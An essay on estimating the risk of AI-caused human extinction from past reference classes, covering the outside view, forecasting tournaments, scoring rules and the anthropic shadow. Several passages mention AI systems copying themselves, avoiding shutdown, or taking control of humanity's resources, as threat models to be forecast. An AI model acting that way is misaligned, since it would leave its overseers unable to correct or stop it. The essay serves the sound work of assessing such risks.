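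Another exchange under taw's post shows how much such theories influence the choice of comparison class without people noticing. The question was whether a bear someone meets is dangerous, given that most land mammals are harmless and most carnivorous predators are not. One commenter objected that the vast majority of carnivorous predators are tiny insects, and suggested "animals bigger than me" as a better class. Nobody changed their mind about the bear, because they already knew that bears are dangerous and were looking for the class that would give the right answer.

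### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem gets easier when there are many cases. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models for predicting which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. If the first gives a patient a 10% chance and the second gives 40%, nobody can tell which is right. But if they disagree like this about thousands of patients, the hospital can check how many of the patients with a much higher figure from the second model were readmitted. The true rate in that group cannot be close to both models' averages, so at least one model is wrong about the group, and the hospital can correct it.

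Each correction lowers a model's squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) by at least a certain amount. Squared error cannot go below zero, so the corrections must end, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone. If the hospital wants agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients and starts from a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that this would take about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 patients.

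They are clear that this does not help with a single case, and forecasters who disagree about AI have only one case. If one of them says 1% and the other 30%, there is no group of similar cases to show whose estimate is further off. The forecasters could instead compete on questions with many outcomes, such as which new technologies went on to kill a thousand people. A commenter under taw's post wanted a project of this kind, with a long list of past disputes, the features of each one coded, and a statistical test of which rules of thumb had picked the winners. Such a project would be well worth having, but whether skill at predicting ordinary harm carries over to existential catastrophe would still be a matter of judgement.

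### Green, grue and computer science

AI belongs to the class of things with two-letter names. Nothing in that class has ended humanity, but nobody would take this as evidence that AI is safe. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a famous example to show how hard it is to explain why some classes support predictions about their members and others don't.

A thing is *grue* if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is the same as the evidence that all emeralds are grue. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald first examined in 2050 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

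The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to rule it out, because "green" can also be defined with a date. Somebody who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, would define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. So one can't rule out bad descriptions by the form of their definitions. Goodman called a description projectible if past cases that fit it support a prediction about new ones. He thought "green" was projectible because people have a long history of using it successfully in predictions.

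One commenter on taw's post dismissed this as pure theory, arguing that everybody knows green is a proper category and grue is not. Another replied that philosophers designed grue to be obviously wrong but hard to exclude by any formal test, and that other cases are less obvious.

"Is computer science" looks like one of the less obvious cases. For many purposes it is an excellent description to project from. New software will have bugs, be easy to copy, and do what its code specifies even where its programmers meant something else. Such predictions have mostly held up for decades. But for existential catastrophe, every program that people could outthink fits both the generalisation that software does not end humanity and the generalisation that software does not end humanity as long as people can outthink it. The two differ only for machines that people can't outthink. Similarly, if someone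 has crossed a lake on foot every January, her crossings support "this lake bears my weight" no better than "this lake bears my weight when it is frozen".

A defender of the record can fairly reply that this argument could be made against any reassuring record. Somebody in 1940 could have said that aeroplanes hold together only below the speed of sound, but later aeroplanes flew faster. Some of these limits are real, though. A lump of uranium-235 can be made larger and larger without exploding, until it reaches critical mass. We need to know about aeroplanes and uranium to tell the two cases apart, and we can't learn that by counting past cases.

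The description seems poorly suited to this purpose, much as "is a cat" is a poor guide to tigers. The defender would do better with something like "machines that people can switch off", which at least names a property that bears on catastrophe. The dispute would then be about whether AI will keep that property.

### Where the outside view earned its reputation

People who argue from the record often say they are taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in the 1970s that people tend to underestimate the cost, duration and risks of their plans. People focus on the plan itself and neglect how similar plans turned out.

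The evidence on planning is good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky retells some of it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). People asked to describe exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Japanese students completed an essay one day before the deadline. They had expected to complete it ten days before, even though they said, when asked, that they usually finished such work one day before.

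The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. The planner finds a class of finished projects, works out the spread of their cost overruns, and places the new project within that spread. The procedure was first used in October 2004, on a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected a cost of £320 million, including a reserve of £64 million, or 25% of the basic estimate. Using past projects, the reviewers found that the line needed a reserve of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. The larger reserve brought the total to £400 million, and they warned that even this was probably too low because the project was at an early stage. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices, so the reviewers' estimate was a good deal closer than the promoters' but still far too low.

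In principle, more evidence should make for a better forecast, so ignoring details needs a justification. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the outside view as ordinary Bayesian reasoning that deliberately leaves out some evidence to make up for the reasoner's faults. If so, it is worth using when people handle the details so badly that they would do better without them, as has been proven for homework and trams.

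In the planning studies, planners were too optimistic about both risks and dates, and the record of similar cases corrected them. People who make the outcome argument use the same method to correct outsiders for being too pessimistic about someone else's plan. That may be justified, but the planning studies do not show that it is. If the studies apply to AI at all, they most directly suggest that companies building it will tend to underestimate what can go wrong.

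### Reference class tennis

People were arguing about whether the outside view applies to AI at least as early as 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on a transhumanist mailing list, one writer held that the method needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of the same die, and that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. The other thought this far too strict. He proposed looking at events that someone had predicted and called unprecedented, and counting how many happened and how long they took. The first writer replied that if the comparison class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

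In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw concluded that anyone who thought hard enough could find a plausible reference class for any conclusion, and he knew of no clear way to choose between classes. His example was climate science. He thought its findings were very probably right if classed as mainstream science, far less secure if classed as highly politicised science, and almost certainly wrong if classed with scientific-sounding prophecies of doom. He made an exception for cases where people agree on the class in advance, as they can with public works.

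In January 2010 he nevertheless classed belief in a coming "singularity", a transformation of the world by superhuman AI, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. He wrote that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0%. He invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI comes out as probable, and doubted that they would. Readers found alternatives easily, and one proposed the shocking things that people had said science would never do, such as flying machines and the transmutation of elements. Several disputed the 0% figure and pointed to the Industrial Revolution.

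The economist Robin Hanson had a different class again. He had argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and then, within a few centuries, came to double about every 15. He counted this as one of a handful of sudden jumps to a faster mode of growth. Yudkowsky summarised the series as follows:

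| Mode | Began | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Farmers | 860 years |
| Industry | about 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

Hanson extrapolated from these that the next mode would double the economy every week or two. Both he and taw used reference classes drawn from the past, and both called their method the outside view. But taw's class implies that nothing much will happen, while Hanson's implies the largest economic change in history.

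Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he would put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. The lesson of that class would be that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. His point was that people will be able to say which class was the right one only after the event, and he did not offer his own choice as evidence. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* comes to much the same conclusion about AI's effects over a decade. It suggests that Hanson would favour one class and Yudkowsky might favour another, and it finds no way to decide between them beforehand.

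Yudkowsky also tried to say when the method does work. Imagine records of more than 150 homework assignments, each showing when the student expected to finish and when she did. A new student says she will finish eight days early. She said much the same about her last three assignments and finished them a day or two early. It is safe to predict that she will finish about a day early, whatever reasons she gives for thinking this time is different. The new assignment differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and much the same causes affect them all. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's four transitions do not meet these conditions, and that the method's success with homework is therefore no reason to trust it with them.

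The clean record of past technologies does better than one might expect on the first part of this test, because writing, antibiotics and the hydrogen bomb are so unlike one another that AI hardly stands out among them. The second part is harder to pass. Different forces have kept antibiotics and hydrogen bombs from ending humanity, so the count of zero catastrophes across all technologies combines the outcomes of many different processes. Computing is more uniform, and the question there is whether programs have been harmless for a reason that will still hold when they are much more capable.

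Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had unfairly described him as wanting to end the gathering of arguments. He said he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's case and had never claimed that one projection settled it. In his view, inside and outside views lie on a continuum and differ in the kind of abstraction they use. Outside views rely on surface features of known value, and inside views on internal features and longer chains of inference. He objected that Yudkowsky's abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving", were poorly grounded. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to close off discussion, but thought that one of Hanson's posts had done so, and that taw's had done so more blatantly. He asked how anyone could proceed once Hanson had declared Hanson's abstractions closer to the surface. Hanson suggested discussing frankly what each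 abstraction leaves out and how well it had served others who used it.

This is the most useful suggestion in the exchange, and it counts against both sides. "Technology" and "computer science" are abstractions too, and anyone who argues from them should explain what they leave out. But Yudkowsky's alternative has little or no track record. He favoured what he called *the weak inside view*, which uses causal reasoning to make only vague, qualitative predictions, such as that growth will speed up. A commenter on taw's earlier post asked for evidence that such predictions do better than chance, and nobody provided any.

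### The hominids

Scott Alexander has proposed a class with the opposite record: hominid species replaced by more intelligent successors. Several human-like species, including the Neanderthals, lived at the same time as our ancestors, and ours is the only one left. Someone who thinks of AI as a more intelligent successor would therefore start from a very high base rate of extinction.

As worded, the class has the outcome built in, because it includes only species that their successors replaced. A fairer class would be species that had to live alongside a more intelligent one, including chimpanzees and gorillas, which still exist. They survive largely at the discretion of human beings, though, and for humanity that position would count as an existential catastrophe. It is also uncertain how well the Neanderthals fit the original class, and one commenter under taw's post thought they were probably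 more intelligent than *Homo sapiens*. The comparison with a new technology is also limited because no hominid designed its successor, tested it or could turn it off.

These objections are reasonable, and they have the same form as the objections to the class of past technologies. In both cases, somebody argues that AI differs from the members of the class in a way that matters. A person who finds such objections decisive against a comparison with the hominids but dismisses them as excuses against a comparison with computer science, or does the reverse, has probably chosen the class to suit the conclusion.

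### Dropping the term

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view". He had found them using the term for reference classes, surveys of experts, deference to conventional wisdom, suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction, a bare hunch that an event is rare, and even a detailed quantitative model of when advanced AI will arrive. The studies of shoppers, students and tram lines support only the use of reference classes, and the other uses have gained credibility by association with it.

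His remedy was for people to name the method they are actually using. Someone who says that AI will be fine "on the outside view" would then have to list the past cases they counted, or admit that the idea of AI ending humanity just sounds too strange to them.

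## What estimates do different reference classes give?

People who argue from past cases rarely list the cases they counted. In 2023, Freitas-Groff gathered six reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking. He estimated how often something like a catastrophe had happened in each class and published his spreadsheet so that others could change his choices. He knew of no earlier attempt and described his own as rough and dependent on many judgement calls.

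His estimates of the chance that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The 2070 date is right only if superhuman AI arrived at about the time he was writing, because his fifty-year figures cover the first fifty years after its arrival. He meant the figures as priors, which people should adjust for what they know about AI in particular.

### Five classes and their fifty-year results

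For each class Freitas-Groff measured how often its members caused extinction or a serious failure, or what share of the available resources they took over, or both. One class, governments and corporations, supplied figures only on resources. These are his results for extinction from the other five:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
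| Known extinction risks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 59% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Two of these numbers are doubtful. The mean for species is 6.7% in his summary but 8.2% in the section where he derives it. The highest figure for AI systems is smaller than the geometric mean beside it, apparently because it is the ten-year value copied into the fifty-year row. The correct figure would be about 0.5%.

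The species class is based on what happened to large animals, such as giant sloths, after humans reached their part of the world. About half of the species died out, as did 67% of the genera (groups of related species). If AI will affect us as we affected those animals, the base rate is about 50%. Freitas-Groff also estimated the rate for a typical clever species. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knew the seven besides humans had not driven anything extinct, so he divided the 50% by eight and got 6.25%. Dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%.

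It isn't obvious that one should divide at all. People worry about superhuman AI because it might be the most capable thing on the planet, and the most capable ape is the one that caused the extinctions. On the other hand, Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Greater intelligence has usually not been enough to give one species power over another. The estimate also depends on how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to kill off the large animals, so an AI that moved at our pace would cause no extinctions in fifty years. Freitas-Groff averaged that assumption with another, under which an AI's pace depends on how much computation it does and fifty years would be plenty of time.

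The class of known extinction risks gives by far the lowest estimates. It includes asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks, nuclear war and other threats whose risk had been estimated with some empirical basis. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so these figures are estimates rather than observed frequencies. The estimate for bioterrorism is about 1 chance in 90,000 per attack. It comes from assuming that the death tolls of attacks follow a power law, in which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate, and extending the curve to an attack that kills eight billion people. Freitas-Groff thought this class was probably too low a benchmark for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and a system pursuing a goal might do it on purpose.

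Freitas-Groff had little faith in the last two classes. For AI systems to date, he fitted curves to the death tolls in a public database of AI incidents, at most a few dozen of which involved deaths. No curve passed a statistical test of fit. The estimates for product defects vary by a factor of nearly three billion because a "defect" can be a recall or a death. About 59% of American car models undergo a recall within fifty years, while the lowest estimate is a rough chance of dying from recalled meat. Neither figure is much use for estimating the risk of extinction unless any serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone, a view he thought plausible enough to deserve some weight.

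He combined the classes by giving the most weight to species, then to known extinction risks, and far less to the rest. Within a class, he weighted estimates equally unless two were nearly the same estimate or one seemed clearly better. With these weights, the arithmetic mean over all the classes is 3.75%, and the geometric mean is 0.03%.

That gap comes from the averaging method alone. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, whereas a tenfold change in the odds for one class changes a geometric mean of odds by the same factor whether those odds are large or small. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is 5% and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Someone could accept every class, measurement and weight that Freitas-Groff chose and still not know whether the risk was one in 27 or one in 3,000.

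### The same inventions, counted three ways

The class of threatening inventions is the closest of the five to the outcome argument. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a story in which they led to something like extinction. None of them actually led to such an outcome. He then applied the Jeffreys formula, which gives the next case a risk of $1/(2n+2)$ after $n$ safe ones.

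He got three answers because he counted the cases in three ways. One count was of fairly distinct categories of threatening invention, and another was of the single inventions. For the last, he looked at technologies now emerging, worked out what share of them come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and assumed that the same share of past technologies would have looked threatening at the time. The number of cases in each count follows from his results by running the formula backwards:

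| What counts as one case | Safe cases | Risk from the next one | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| A single threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| An estimate from today's emerging technologies | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The upper bounds use the 1% level of surprise. If each of seven threatening inventions carried a 49% risk, the chance of getting through all seven would be 1%.

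All three rows cover the same history, but the risk in the last row is ten times the risk in the middle one. The better count depends on where the danger comes from. A new warhead design adds little to the danger of an all-out nuclear war, whereas each new way of altering germs might release something unstoppable. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that his definition of a threatening invention was subjective. He also applied it in 2023, and someone in 1900 would surely have listed different inventions.

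The number of safe cases matters this much only because the Jeffreys prior starts from even odds. If we use the adjusted version of Laplace's rule and start from a risk of 1 in 1,000, the estimated risk is 0.099% after seven safe cases and 0.093% after 81.

Freitas-Groff suggested treating his extinction figures for inventions as something like an upper bound, partly because of that starting point. The figures also leave out everything else we know, such as that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. He was more confident in treating the last column this way.

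He was more comfortable using the list to estimate the chance that an invention transforms the world. Some inventions, such as writing, have done so, which makes the prior matter less. On this estimate, a potentially transformative invention has about an 18% chance of actually transforming the world. Based on this and the shares of resources that humans, governments and companies have taken over, he expected AI to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources. This might not be a catastrophe, since people might still decide what the AI systems do with those resources. But permanent disempowerment would be one, and he placed the chance of existential catastrophe between his figures for extinction and his figures for control. Even if the clean record is a reason to dismiss extinction, it isn't a reason to dismiss the figures for control, because those come from reference classes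 where the outcome has happened.

### Counting disasters that did happen

When a record contains no catastrophes, the estimated rate depends heavily on the prior, so one alternative is to count more common events. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour for events that killed at least 1% of the people then alive in less than a decade. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt calls these events catastrophes, but none was existential, because humanity recovered from all of them.

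Above the 1% threshold, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the death toll, so events that kill 10% of humanity happen about once every five centuries, or 0.2% a year. That gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

If the same proportion held for an event that killed everybody, its rate would be 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. Steinhardt didn't extend the line that far, and there are good reasons not to. The rule already breaks down for events below 1%, which are less common in his data than it predicts, and the survivors of a plague or a war are often the people hardest to reach. Still, the result is nearly 200 times Freitas-Groff's mean for known extinction risks, though both numbers come from extending curves far past the last observation.

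Steinhardt replied to people who say that technology has made the past irrelevant. He argued that "the mere presence of technology cannot move us far above the base rate", because people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe, even by his much lower standard. This is a careful version of the outcome argument. Under it, being new is not in itself a reason to expect disaster from a technology, but a particular technology may have some other property that is.

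The premise depends on how one classifies events. A war fought with bombers and machine guns is counted as a war rather than a technological disaster. Steinhardt also looked at lists of technological disasters but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller. Such lists, however, consist mostly of accidents. Technology has a worse record if one also counts deliberate killings with new weapons. Steinhardt granted that a large nuclear war could make technology a direct cause of catastrophe.

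He then looked for what the past disasters had in common and found a few recurring causes: natural events on a very large scale, organisms that copy themselves and meet victims with no defences, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI looked worrying to him because it can copy itself and might coordinate in far larger groups than people can. He counted the harmlessness of other technologies in AI's favour, but thought that almost none of them shared these properties. The count of past events gave a 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he estimated that AI adds 10 percentage points to this. He did not derive the 10 points from the count, and left their justification for another essay.

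Steinhardt's work on extinct species also complicates the high figures in the species class. Most predators never wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. The exceptions are predators that have other food and reach prey with no experience of them, as humans did when they arrived in Australia and the Americas. Freitas-Groff reports that between 62% and 80% of large animals died out there, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors. A changing climate also contributed, and according to the review that Steinhardt followed, it probably caused most of the extinctions in Eurasia.

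Steinhardt concluded that a newcomer typically destroys a species only if the newcomer does not rely on that species to multiply, so the figures of 50% and 67% do not reflect greater intelligence alone. An AI that needs people to run the power stations and make the chips would not meet this condition until it could do without them.

### Forecasters with different starting points

Instead of choosing a reference class, one can ask good forecasters to weigh everything together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest such attempt. In 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts on various dangers went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading one another. Forecasting closed at the end of October,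 a month before ChatGPT was released.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of answers on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

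The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Few participants changed their minds, although they were offered money for persuading others.

Both groups' estimates may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute expected this effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, but it would have to be far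 weaker for the difference between 0.38% and 3% to mean much.

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts whom the study's funder and other effective altruists had recommended. For eight weeks they read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

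The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a comfortable but permanent loss of control. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not seem to explain the disagreement. The two groups also differed little about the near future. One of the best questions the study found that would have an answer by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

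Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar estimates for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Some sceptics said they regarded a 1% risk as high.

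Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the groups' different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both comparisons stand in for a measured risk. The first is a general record of stability, much like the clean record of technology, and the second is the species class in Freitas-Groff's table. Eight weeks of argument barely moved anyone from one to the other, which suggests that the choice of class influenced people's estimates more than the arguments did.

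One way to try to judge who was right is to check the tournament's other predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%.

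Across all 38 questions, though, the more worried group was about as accurate as the other, and the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and her view of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, which offers some comfort to a defender of the clean record. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. But such a rule will look good in most three-year periods, including the one before a catastrophe.

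### Can scoring expose an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers shouldn't use numbers like these. They accept that car insurers can learn from past drivers, because choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to predict but still resemble earlier ones. But they argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. In their view, we can learn nothing from the fate of other species, the Industrial Revolution or past accidents about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

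They allow one exception among existential risks. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory links the small failures of AI to its largest possible ones. The same objection applies to Freitas-Groff's curves for AI incidents, as he had already pointed out.

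Without a reference class or a theory, people might still trust a forecaster with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against this. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many predictions would it take before we could be 95% sure that F would have the better score?

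With the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the answer is about a trillion. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is about a hundred million. Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for G's habit to matter, and even there it costs G very little. Writing $\epsilon$ for the lowest probability G will give, the expected Brier scores differ by

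$$\int_0^{\epsilon} (\epsilon - p)^2\,dp = \frac{\epsilon^3}{3}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is about 3 parts in 10 million, which is much smaller than the effect of luck in the other 99% of the events. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

The conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so luck affects each separately. If they predicted the same events, their luck would cancel wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 predictions would be enough under either rule. That is still far too many for a human, who would need more than 270 years at one a day. A more direct check is to see how often the events to which G gave 1% happened. If their true probability were one in a million, G's error would soon be clear, since 300 independent events with a true probability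 of 1% have only a 5% chance of all not happening.

The arithmetic for a clean record also applies to a forecaster. If an expert gives each of 300 events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that can show the estimate was too high, provided the events are alike in the way that matters. Somebody could collect that many cases for storms or bankruptcies. Nobody can for AI and extinction, and an expert who overrates one risk may not overrate another. The practical point therefore still holds, though more because comparable cases are lacking than because of the mathematics of scoring.

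Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may add to this, because the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They mention that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what people may do.

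A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they say in the same essay. They recommend policies that would be worth having even if the danger were negligible. The reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also be good if the danger turned out to be high.

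### What a spread of estimates can be used for

In response to the complaint that people can always find a reference class to suit them, Freitas-Groff agreed that there are many classes and that his own work left plenty of room for "reference class tennis". But he argued that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a wide spread of estimates still shows which comparisons a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low one.

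Readers can use his table that way without trusting any of its numbers. To get a 50% risk of extinction from past cases, they have to compare AI with humans arriving among animals that had never met them, and leave the other apes out of the comparison. To get one in 20,000, they have to treat AI like known threats such as asteroids and supernovas, which have no aims and cannot adapt. The record of threatening inventions gives a few per cent if they start from even odds, and almost any smaller number if they start lower. People can argue about each of these choices, but not about a bare "20%" or "0.12%".

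This only partly answers the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insights, and deny only that they can justify a number to a sceptical public. Freitas-Groff's results do little to contradict that, since two ways of averaging the same estimates give answers that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Their claim that the reference classes are uninformative is harder to accept. The history of large animals suggests that the danger from a newcomer depends not only on its intelligence but also on how suddenly it arrives and whether it needs the species it meets. We can ask whether an AI system would arrive suddenly and whether it would need us, and the answers should affect how dangerous we think it is, even if we can't turn them into a percentage.

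## Could we have observed a record that was not clean?

If a technology had killed everyone in 1950, nobody would be alive to add it to the record. Anyone who checks will therefore find zero extinctions, whether humanity was safe all along or extraordinarily lucky. All the estimates so far have overlooked this, because they treat the absence of human extinction as an observation that could have turned out otherwise. This objection, that "you can only go extinct once", appears in *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss worries about AI as doomsday prophecy.

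The objection appeals to an observation selection effect, which arises when what someone wants to measure is correlated with whether she is there to measure it. *Observer selection effects* illustrates this with queues. If a slow queue takes twice as long as a fast one, a person who joins each equally often spends two-thirds of her queueing time in the slow one, so at a random moment in a queue, she is more likely to be in the slow one.

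This kind of selection could explain only why the record contains no extinction, because people who had been permanently disempowered could still look back and see what had happened.

### Five technologies

Suppose a civilisation has built five technologies and is still alive. Either all five were harmless, or each carried a 50% chance of extinction, and at the start the two possibilities were equally plausible. If the technologies were harmless, survival was certain. If they were dangerous, its probability was

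$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32}$$

The likelihood ratio is 32, so the odds that the technologies were harmless go from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. If a sixth technology is of the same kind as the first five, the risk of extinction from it is half of the remaining 3%, or about 1.5%.

On the strong selection view, this calculation is a mistake. The people doing it would have seen survival either way, so they should ask how probable a clean record is given that somebody is there to read it. That probability is 1 on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1, the probability that the technologies were harmless stays at 50%, and the risk from the sixth is 25%. Even a civilisation that had survived 500 such technologies would still put the risk from the next one at 25%.

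### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues for the selection view using natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In its simplest model, there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

Imagine 200 planets like that. Eruptions happen on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those. At the end, 110 planets still have people, and only 10 of the 110 have an eruption in their past. Somebody who took this frequency for the true one would put the chance of an eruption at 9% when it is really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. If $P$ is the chance of the disaster and $Q$ is the chance of surviving it, the factor is

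$$\frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

The overconfidence produced by a clean record grows without limit as $Q$, the probability that humanity survives the event, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories we could not have observed. For example, geologists have found no trace of a 100-kilometre object hitting the Earth in the past million years, but if one had hit, no humans would be here to find the trace.

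One remedy is to use evidence that does not depend on our survival. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes instead of counting craters, and they can use their knowledge of nearby stars to estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole. An equivalent for a new technology is harder to think of, since we have no other civilisations to observe.

### Why survival can still be evidence

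Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the planets but denies that it makes our own record misleading. He finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues unclear, but on his reading they neglect the fact that a planet with frequent deadly eruptions is unlikely to have people on it for long. Our being here is therefore evidence that the rate of such eruptions is low.

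For example, suppose that eleven million-year periods have passed, with an eruption in only one of them, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We want to compare an eruption rate of 1 in 11 per period with a rate of 1 in 2.

| Evidence | Rate it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, one period had an eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
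| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

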